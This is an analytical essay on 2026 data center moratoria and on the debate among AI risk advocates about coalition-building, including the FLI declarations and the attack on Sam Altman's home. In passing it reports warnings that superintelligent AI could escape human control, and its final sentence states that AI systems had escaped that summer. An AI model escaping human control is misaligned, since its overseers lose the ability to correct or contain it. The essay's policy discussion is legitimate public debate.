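In May, Hochul told reporters that she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium", but by October the pause was a centerpiece of her reelection campaign (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). The scale of the proposals seems to have been part of the reason she changed her mind. By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, and more than two-thirds of that had entered the queue in 2025 (DLA Piper, 2026, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York*). Kelles says the total is almost double what all the households in the state use.

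Neither measure distinguishes AI from other uses of computers. The order covers sites that store data or deliver video as well as those that run AI, and it exempts university research. An AI company could also keep training its next model in another state.

### What opponents say moves them

In her summary of the bill, Kelles mentions utility bills, noise, pollution of air, water and soil, lost farmland and electronic waste. Brookings adds that companies' secrecy about their projects makes residents suspicious, and that some people also worry about jobs and the power of large technology companies. A nearby data center is the only part of an AI company that most people ever see, so it can become a target for all of these complaints.

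Extinction comes up more often in national politicians' speeches than in local disputes. When Sanders announced the moratorium bill, he warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control and threaten the human race. He also talked about unemployment, democracy, war and children. His longer statement, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, discusses surveillance, deepfakes, electricity bills and water, and says that one Meta data center in Louisiana will use as much electricity as 1.6 million homes. Food & Water Watch's description of the bill does not include human control of AI among the conditions for lifting the moratorium. If that description is complete, Congress could meet every condition without making superintelligence any safer.

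The best evidence on why ordinary people oppose data centers is a poll by Heatmap, a climate news outlet, which let opponents explain their reasons in their own words. Very few gave a reason related to catastrophic risk. The blogger Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI but often defends data centers, concludes that the backlash is mostly about data centers themselves. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded the advocacy group Evitable, argues instead in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters want a pause on AI itself.

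These claims conflict less than they seem to. People asked why they oppose a data center will naturally talk about the data center, so the poll can't show whether they would also support a pause on AI. They might, even if that isn't why they went to the town board meeting. An AI risk group that wants their support for a pause would still have to ask for it separately.

### Food & Water Watch and superintelligence

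Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for safe food, clean water and a livable climate, based its call for a moratorium on concerns about fossil fuels, pollution, farmland and noise, along with threats to the economy, children and democracy. By September 2026 it was asking supporters to write to Congress about the risk of extinction from AI. The letter in its *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that an Anthropic scientist had put the chance of AI destroying humanity above 10 percent. The letter supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place.

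In November two of the group's staff went further in an article on its website, filed under "Data Centers". *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) describes American AI companies such as Anthropic as a threat to the economy, democracy and the planet.

This is a clear case of an opponent of data centers adopting a demand of the AI risk advocates while keeping its own premise, since the letter to Congress also complains about "dirty AI data centers". The digital rights group Fight for the Future took a similar step. Its director, Evan Greer, says in *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that nobody should trust the companies to regulate themselves, but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous.

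The change may be due more to events than to persuasion by risk advocates. Both groups were responding partly to statements from AI companies, whose leaders had begun calling for a pause that September. At the start of December, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Sanders and Casar were still promoting their bill, while AI safety experts warned that the slower timetable Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed would not be enough. The positions of two national organizations also can't establish what the residents of Lysander think.

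### Training, everyday use and relocation

AI companies use data centers mainly to train new models and to run finished ones to answer people's questions (inference). The largest training runs need a great deal of computing power in one place, while inference can be spread over many sites. AI risk advocates mainly want to slow the training of the most capable models, because new dangerous abilities are most likely to appear there.

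Masley estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and says that no local or state government has blocked one yet. Training sites need power and empty land, so companies can often put them far from neighbors who might object. The clearest exception is Colossus, the Memphis site where Elon Musk's xAI trains models. The NAACP has sued xAI over pollution there. An air-quality lawsuit that shut part of such a site might affect frontier AI more than many town moratoria would.

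Developers can also move blocked projects. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes one that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth* says that if one state doesn't build data centers, another will. Expensive delays make moving easier to justify. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. Utilities building reactors faced similar costs in the 1970s, but they had to build near their customers, which AI companies usually don't have to do.

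Noahpinion argued that state bans hardly mattered if only Democratic states passed them, since the industry could go to places like Texas. The Texas moratorium weakens that argument, at least for relocation within the United States.

### How much delay a moratorium buys

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a one-year data center ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley reports this figure without showing the calculation, and adds that it assumes nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. If they were built elsewhere, the delay would be shorter.

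A simple calculation, which may not be Narayanan's, shows how the number could be so small. Suppose that without the ban, the country's computing capacity would triple in a year and the state would receive 2 percent of the new capacity, an average state's share. With the ban, the country ends the year with 2.96 times its original capacity instead of 3 times. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it makes up the difference in about 107 hours, or four and a half days.

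The 107-hour delay shrinks to between 5 and 10 hours only if about 5 to 9 percent of it reaches frontier AI. This is plausible because most new data centers would have served everyday use and because models also improve through better algorithms. But the estimate depends heavily on that assumption and on the state. The delay would be roughly ten times as long for a state that would have received 20 percent of the new capacity.

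Under the same assumptions, a year-long national halt to new capacity would put the country a full year behind. If 5 to 9 percent of that delay still reached frontier AI, it would slow frontier AI by 17 to 34 days. The true share would probably be higher, since a national halt would also stop new training campuses, but companies could respond by giving more of their existing computers to research and fewer to customers. Some critics of the Sanders bill who fear superintelligence guess that a one-year freeze might delay frontier AI by months.

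The strongest case for a national halt to data center construction assumes that the halt would last for years. Some forecasters who model AI research estimate that if the computing power for experiments stopped growing, getting from AI that can automate programming to superintelligence would take about four years, roughly three times as long as otherwise. Companies would have to be unable to expand their computing power for that whole period, even abroad. Masley accepts that a national moratorium might be good policy if it came with strict export controls to limit China's progress. Krueger would target the chips themselves, which would affect computers in any country.

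Investors may slow construction more than state or federal law. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) attributes that month's $3 trillion fall in the stock market mainly to doubt about AI profits, because the shares of AI companies had been falling before the midterms. The research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors mostly for financial reasons, and the same could happen with data centers.

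### Masley's objections

Masley thinks the backlash is neutral to somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he says he is unsure. He has written for a year and a half about false claims in the movement, such as that every chatbot question uses a bottle of water. He cites a news story whose headline suggested that a data center's water use had dried up people's taps, although the problem in the story came from building the center, not running it. AI risk advocates already ask the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction, so he thinks they can't risk repeating claims they know are wrong.

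This is a good reason not to repeat the claims, but a weaker reason to avoid the people who believe them. Masley himself wants advocates to talk to opponents of data centers as respected friends who are wrong about one question, and he knows of no AI safety group that spreads the bad statistics. Advocates can also ask for the facts. Hochul's order requires a public study of data centers' effects on water, energy and air, which anyone who thinks the water claims are false should welcome.

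His second objection is that environmental anger encourages people to believe AI is useless. People who see a chatbot's answer as a shocking waste of electricity find it hard to believe that the chatbot is also a powerful new technology, so they avoid the tools and never see how fast they are improving. This seems to be a real effect, but Food & Water Watch has called data centers dirty and superintelligence dangerous in the same letter.

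Masley also worries about symbolic victories. If one candidate promises to ban data centers and another promises strict rules for the most capable models, voters may see the first as tougher on the companies, even though the ban would leave the dangerous models unregulated. After the ban passes, they may feel that the government has dealt with AI. Hochul's campaign shows that a moratorium can appeal even to a politician who resisted it five months earlier.

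Some evidence so far goes against this worry. New York already had a law on frontier models, and Sanders, after opposing data centers, went on to propose a bill against superintelligence. But one senator is limited evidence, and Sanders had been talking about extinction from the start. A governor who needed only to satisfy voters about electricity bills would have less reason to go on to address the risks of advanced AI.

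A fourth objection is that opposition to data centers could make AI development harder to monitor. Frontier training currently needs a few very large sites that are easy to find, and Masley fears that opposition to large buildings will push companies to spread their computers across many smaller sites. Davis Polk has already advised clients to consider whether they can restructure their projects to fall below New York's 50-megawatt threshold. Dispersal would be a serious problem for a treaty, because inspectors would have to find many small sites. But some supporters of moratoria think a ban on building large data centers would be unusually easy to verify because the sites are so visible.

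Other AI risk advocates have objected to Sanders's bill mainly because of who proposed it. They expect the technology industry's allies to cite it as proof that AI regulation is left-wing environmentalism, which would make it harder to pass rules on computing power. They would prefer a treaty against superintelligence that both parties could support. After the midterms, Donald Trump did blame Democrats' success for the fall in the stock market. The Texas moratorium and the mixed politics of local opposition count against the objection, although Sanders is much more partisan than a town board.

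Jeff Hauser rejects such hesitation in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026), arguing that people who truly expect a catastrophe should be willing to sacrifice some of their preferred policies to prevent it. This is reasonable, since someone who expects extinction shouldn't refuse help because an ally exaggerates how much water servers use. But a sacrifice only makes sense if it reduces the risk, and Narayanan's estimate suggests that a state moratorium would barely do so. The better argument for an alliance is that it introduces thousands of already organized people to the question of superintelligence, which Masley also sees as its main potential benefit.

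Some people on the left also doubt moratoria, but for other reasons. Jacobin's article calls blocking construction a "tempting shortcut" and argues that the real task is to give the public control over how AI develops.

### Construction unions and the industry

A pause on data centers takes jobs from construction workers. ChatAI's *New York Lawmakers Move to Freeze New Data Centers* predicted that unions would resist New York's bill because they had opposed similar pauses. They fought a moratorium on gas-powered cryptocurrency mining, which Governor Hochul signed anyway in 2022. Other workers have more to gain from a pause. An electrician may earn good money for two years building a data center, and the models it runs may then replace an accountant in the same town.

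That split makes it hard for a labor federation to endorse a halt. The AFL-CIO includes both construction unions and unions whose members fear losing their jobs to AI. Coal miners had a reason to march at the 1980 rally against reactors because closing the reactors would have increased demand for coal, but few workers would gain jobs directly from a halt to data centers.

Legislators in New York tried to make their bill easier for the building trades to accept by requiring prevailing wages, apprenticeships and American steel. Kelles says these provisions don't seem to come from any of the earlier data center bills that went into the bill, so negotiators presumably added them to reduce union opposition. They improve the jobs after the pause but don't replace the ones lost during it.

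The largest AI companies don't seem to have fought very hard against local opposition. Masley's impression is that they usually go elsewhere and spend little of their revenue on the problem. OpenAI tried reassurance in April 2026 with a policy guide about keeping people first, which Food & Water Watch dismissed as "insincere platitudes". Economists and free-market writers have made much of the public case against moratoria. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that the electric grid's problems predate the AI boom. Electricity demand was fairly flat for about two decades, so utilities were unprepared when it rose, and slow permitting and equipment shortages made things worse.

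Companies may find it cheaper to settle with opponents than to persuade them. If a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt site more than $500 million, its owner can afford to pay for power lines, union wages and a fund for local schools. New York Governor Kathy Hochul has told state agencies to work out similar terms. Many residents and unions could reasonably accept them, and the data centers would then open without any new limit on the AI models they run.

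## The argument among AI risk advocates about joining a broader movement

By 2026, many people in town halls, unions and churches were angry at the AI industry. AI risk advocates disagree about whether to build one movement with them. Supporters think a small circle of experts will lose to the industry, while opponents think a broad movement would win laws that do nothing to prevent human extinction. The opponents have a strong case against merging with other campaigns but a weaker one against working with them.

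### The case for joining

Two of the most outspoken supporters came from outside AI research. Alex McCoy is head of left coalition at Humans First, a political advocacy group. John Sherman worked in television and video for decades and knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article predicting that a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone. He now runs GuardRail Now, a nonprofit that explains the danger to the public. Both men made their case in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a Transformer article about bringing in people from outside the field.

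McCoy first argues that advocates on their own can never match the industry's money and influence, so they need allies with voters behind them. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026 and claimed to have raised $140 million. McCoy also expects Congress to pass some AI law whatever the advocates do, and thinks the groups that take part will decide what it says.

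The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws mostly supports his argument, since voters who phoned in beat a much richer industry. But the groups behind that vote had no common program. Risk advocates evidently need allies, but not necessarily a single movement. They also have some money of their own. In early 2026 the Future of Life Institute started an advertising campaign in five states that, according to Hardin, will cost up to $8 million.

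Supporters also point out that few people put extinction first. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, it came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Sherman's own main concern is extinction, but he thinks advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines a family in Ohio where the father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data center is going up behind the school, and a daughter wants to leave college for construction work. An organizer could talk to this family about any of those things before mentioning superintelligence. McCoy says that the people whom AI already hurts will fight hardest, and that the field has few of them. Women, for example, are more than twice as concerned about AI as men but hold few of its technical jobs.

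People can rank extinction low among their concerns and still support measures to prevent it. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 69% of likely voters wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until someone proves it safe. But people can agree with a proposal in a poll and otherwise never think about it. Their agreement suggests that a law would be popular, but the ranking is a better guide to who will come to a meeting, so Sherman is probably right about recruiting. If members care least about extinction, though, their leaders will be tempted to give up that demand first. Sherman's plan works only if many recruits change their priorities after they join. Food & Water Watch, which came to AI through data centers, started campaigning against superintelligence, but it is only one organization.

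Some critics of the industry have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. An organizer can therefore probably mention both. The experiments didn't test situations where an advocate has to choose one, such as a lobbyist's only meeting with a senator.

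The most ambitious argument for joining is that all these harms have the same source, a few companies that can make decisions for everyone without oversight. On this view, it doesn't matter politically whether AI is an oversold product that discriminates against job applicants or a step toward superintelligence, because the remedy in both cases is to restrict the companies. McCoy likewise calls lost jobs, surveillance and data centers "symptoms" of a concentration of power among unaccountable investors and executives.

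This works well for demands such as legal liability, outside audits or a halt to research. It fails where the danger doesn't depend on who owns the AI. If Congress nationalized the AI companies and sent every household a share of the profits, most of the complaint about billionaires would disappear, but a government laboratory could still lose control of a superintelligent system. Some risk advocates also think the policies most likely to prevent extinction, such as a halt negotiated with China, are so drastic that politicians will adopt them only if they understand the danger fairly accurately. These advocates think talk about present harms mostly takes time away from explaining superintelligence.

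### The case against

In a September 2025 essay against building a movement, Leicht argued that AI safety has two political assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's real but vague support for regulation, and that organizing a movement would put both at risk.

Leicht argues partly that the right demands keep changing. As examples of demands that would be unworkable today, he gives a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and a rule that applies to any model trained with more than about 10^25 calculations. Experts can quickly drop an outdated threshold, but members of a movement who have marched for it may see the change as a betrayal. Leicht also mentions the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with different motives behind one demand but could not move them on to another issue afterward.

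This is a good reason not to ask a crowd to support a technical threshold, but it is a weaker objection to demanding an outcome. Leicht wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, a demand that does not depend on how companies train their models. Voters likewise supported Randall Forsberg's nuclear freeze and left verification to specialists. Someone still has to turn such a demand into law, and the freeze lost most of its content at that stage.

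Leicht also argues that members could not see whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits and still know whether they are succeeding. Nobody can count reductions in the chance of extinction. People might even celebrate a change that makes things worse, such as companies keeping their best models for internal use instead of releasing them. He is right, but a visible measure can also end a movement early. Campaigners against nuclear fallout could measure strontium-90 in children's teeth, and much of their support disappeared once nuclear tests moved underground. AI incidents now give advocates something to count, though a year with few reported incidents might only mean that companies had become better at hiding them.

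His third worry is that other causes will take over the movement. Because the case for extinction risk is complicated, he expects organizers to recruit through anger at corporations, inequality or environmental damage. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, is more hopeful. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, she says that climate groups with very different tactics hold together because they all want to slow global warming. Critics of AI have no such common aim, though she thinks they might find one if they met regularly.

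In February 2026, PauseAI UK protested in London with Pull the Plug, a group with a broader set of complaints about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that 300 people attended at the peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. A sympathetic attendee wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* that the day felt like a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies. Speakers mentioned extinction a few times, but someone also handed out leaflets against designer babies. The attendee guessed that Pull the Plug had arranged most of the speakers.

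The joint event therefore drew a much larger crowd, but PauseAI apparently controlled little of what that crowd heard. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, seems to have expected this risk. He wrote that he had kept the two groups' names, sign-up pages and demands separate, and he announced a March Against AI Extinction for November 21 under PauseAI's name alone. PauseAI US instead requires its members to support its proposed pause, whatever their reasons for worrying about AI. Neither approach requires the combined movement that Leicht warns about.

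Other advocates see joint protests as a chance to persuade. *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, a 2026 appeal to people in AI safety, argues that they can influence conversations outside their own circle only by taking part in them. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of AI would instead overwhelm the alliance, and gave data centers' water use as an example. Large alliances can also make people less candid, because an advocate who thinks an ally's claim about water is false has a reason to keep quiet. Andy Masley objects to the campaign against data centers partly because he thinks repeating such claims would do advocates too much harm.

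### Adding other issues to a bill

If risk advocates have to share a bill with other causes, it matters whether the extra provisions make the bill more popular. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes studied this for climate policy in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US* (2020) by asking Americans to choose between policy packages whose contents varied at random. Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee increased support for the climate package.

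Surveys like this measure what people think of a package, but not whether Congress would pass it or keep it. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 combined clean energy subsidies with cheaper prescription drugs and passed without a single Republican vote. Three years later, Republicans cut back many of the subsidies in the same budget law from which the Senate had removed the ban on state AI laws. A package that appeals mainly to one party can pass but not last. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become polarized in this way and that AI campaigners had to avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

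### Credibility and its limits

Leicht's last argument is that politicians care little about the votes of 5,000 activists but do care if those activists seem to represent millions of people. For this reason, he thought donor-funded organizing would have weakened the calls before the Senate vote. He expects it would also lead politicians to dismiss people who would have complained anyway. Trump administration officials were already watching where AI safety groups got their money.

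He also expects any extreme statement to hurt moderate experts. Sherman's case is one example. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down.

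But relying on credibility has not worked especially well either. Experts with access to officials helped shape President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded, and the European Union's AI Act, which the EU then moved to weaken and delay. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts in about 2024, insularity was one of the main complaints about their field. An expert who persuades one administration may have to start again with the next, while policies backed by a constituency might be harder to reverse.

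Leicht instead proposes narrow organizations that each represent a real group, such as young people, workers or artists. His model is Encode, the youth advocacy group, which has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. This seems better than either a merged movement or no organizing at all, because each group can keep its own cause. But his own objection still partly applies, because opponents could call these groups artificial too if AI safety donors paid for a dozen of them.

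### Two declarations

The Future of Life Institute published a narrow document, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on October 22, 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and a broad one, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, less than five months later.

| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | March 2026 |
| Demand | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | The same prohibition and 32 other principles |
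| Signatures | 71,390 people by July 2026 | 908 people and 313 organizations by December 2026 |
| Text endorsed | One exact sentence | The "spirit" of the principles |
| Duties for signers | None | None |

The individual signature counts of the statement and the declaration aren't comparable, because the declaration invites only organizations and prominent people to sign. Many of the best-known names are on both, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. According to a Future of Life Institute newsletter, the statement's signers also included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The declaration mainly added organizations, such as unions and churches, which have members and staff.

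The statement made the more precise demand, but its signers still understood it differently. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* quotes some of the signers. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt thought that companies who talk about superintelligence mean AI that imitates people, grooms children and sells advertising. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but only a requirement for adequate safety measures. This looks like one of Critch's conflationary alliances. The differences do less harm here, though, because all three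 men signed the same one-sentence call for a prohibition.

The declaration offers less protection, because legislators could enact most of its principles and leave out the prohibition. Several of the others, such as sharing the wealth that AI creates and holding AI therapists to professional duties, assume that companies will keep building and selling the technology. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute added its own statement, which endorsed the declaration's five headings and asked for eight policies, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and training. None of the eight concerns superintelligence. The institute also said AI is too limited to replace workers' knowledge and hands-on experience, which is close to the opposite of what risk advocates believe.

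Signing the declaration didn't commit anyone to vote, pay or oppose a bill. Mustafa Suleyman, a prominent signer, had announced in November 2025 that Microsoft was forming a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He could argue that this is consistent with the declaration because he intends his version to stay under human control, but a text that both he and PauseAI can sign doesn't restrict either of them much. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, another signer, praised the Trump administration's AI framework in the same month.

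The declaration did produce relationships. About 90 people attended the meeting in New Orleans, and according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), none knew who else was coming until they walked in. Church leaders sat beside union representatives. Research on coalitions suggests that such personal ties matter a great deal for later cooperation, so the meeting may prove more useful than the declaration itself.

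The institute's polls deserve some caution. For the statement, it found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure presumably counts everyone outside the 5%, including people who were unsure or wanted milder rules. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), which surveyed 1,004 likely voters for the declaration, made respondents choose between opposing statements. They preferred human control to speed by 80% to 10%, but the question didn't cover what they would give up for it.

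### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that he had kerosene, a lighter and a document that described a plan to kill Altman and warned of humanity's "impending extinction". In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and arson, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. In July his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail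 at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

AI risk groups immediately condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the accused had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over two years but had no role in the organization and attended no events. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. Stop AI, a group that blocks and pickets AI offices, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting when told it would.

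Supporters of the industry blamed the risk advocates' message. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should look at what they had helped to incite. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan (2026) called the accused a PauseAI member, which PauseAI denies, and described the attack as the predictable result of an ideology. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized these groups, made a more careful argument, telling Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalize young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence.

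Her explanation is plausible, since a person who believes that one act could save everyone may think almost anything is justified. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, rejected the blame but agreed that people can misread arguments with such high stakes as permission for extreme action. He wants groups to work to prevent that. But one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens, particularly if the accused was psychotic. AI executives, including Altman, have also said that the technology could cause mass destruction. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people shouldn't confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force.

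Supporters of a broad movement drew the opposite lesson. PauseAI said that without peaceful organizations, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Transformer suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public before building a coalition that could turn fear into political action. It also noted that decades of warnings about climate change had not produced comparable violence against oil executives. The accused's history weakens this argument, because he had belonged to a peaceful group's forum for about two years before allegedly turning to violence. PauseAI can fairly reply that nobody knows how many others its protests have kept from doing something similar.

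Opposition to AI for other reasons carries some of the same danger. Days before the attack on Sam Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had backed a data center. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. Researchers at Princeton counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centers. Many people outside the AI safety field joked online about the attack on Altman's home or praised it, and Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, found a generational divide in the reaction. Fortune (2026) noted that a less extreme but much broader hostility to AI had been growing. An AI risk group that kept to its own subject would still have had to answer for the attack on Altman's home, and one that joined a broader movement might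 have to answer for the Indianapolis shooting as well.

### What radical tactics do to moderates

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's extreme wing helps or harms its moderates. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), which reports two online experiments with 2,772 people about animal rights and climate campaigns. When one group used radical tactics, people supported a moderate group in the same movement more, apparently because the moderate group looked reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

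Ostarek and colleagues' *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024) found a similar pattern in real protests. It surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's ring motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This is a correlation, and blocking a road is very different from trying to kill someone. Chenoweth and Schock's 2015 study of mass nonviolent campaigns found that armed groups fighting for the same cause didn't reliably help or hurt the campaigns, but that campaigns with such groups alongside them tended to attract fewer participants.

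Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell them apart, but he doubts the public could do this in AI safety, where the same donors might fund both. The attack on Altman's home partly supports his doubt. PauseAI bans its members from illegal activity, and its American leader, Holly Elmore, had expelled Stop AI's two founders because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI later removed both founders too. In November 2025, callers told police that one of them had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told employees to shelter in place. Yet after the attack, reporters still had to explain that PauseAI and Stop AI were different organizations.

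The attack does not seem to have hurt the advocates much in Congress, where December's AI bills were stronger than any before the attack. But AI systems had escaped that summer, which probably increased support for regulation, and that support might have grown even faster without the attack.
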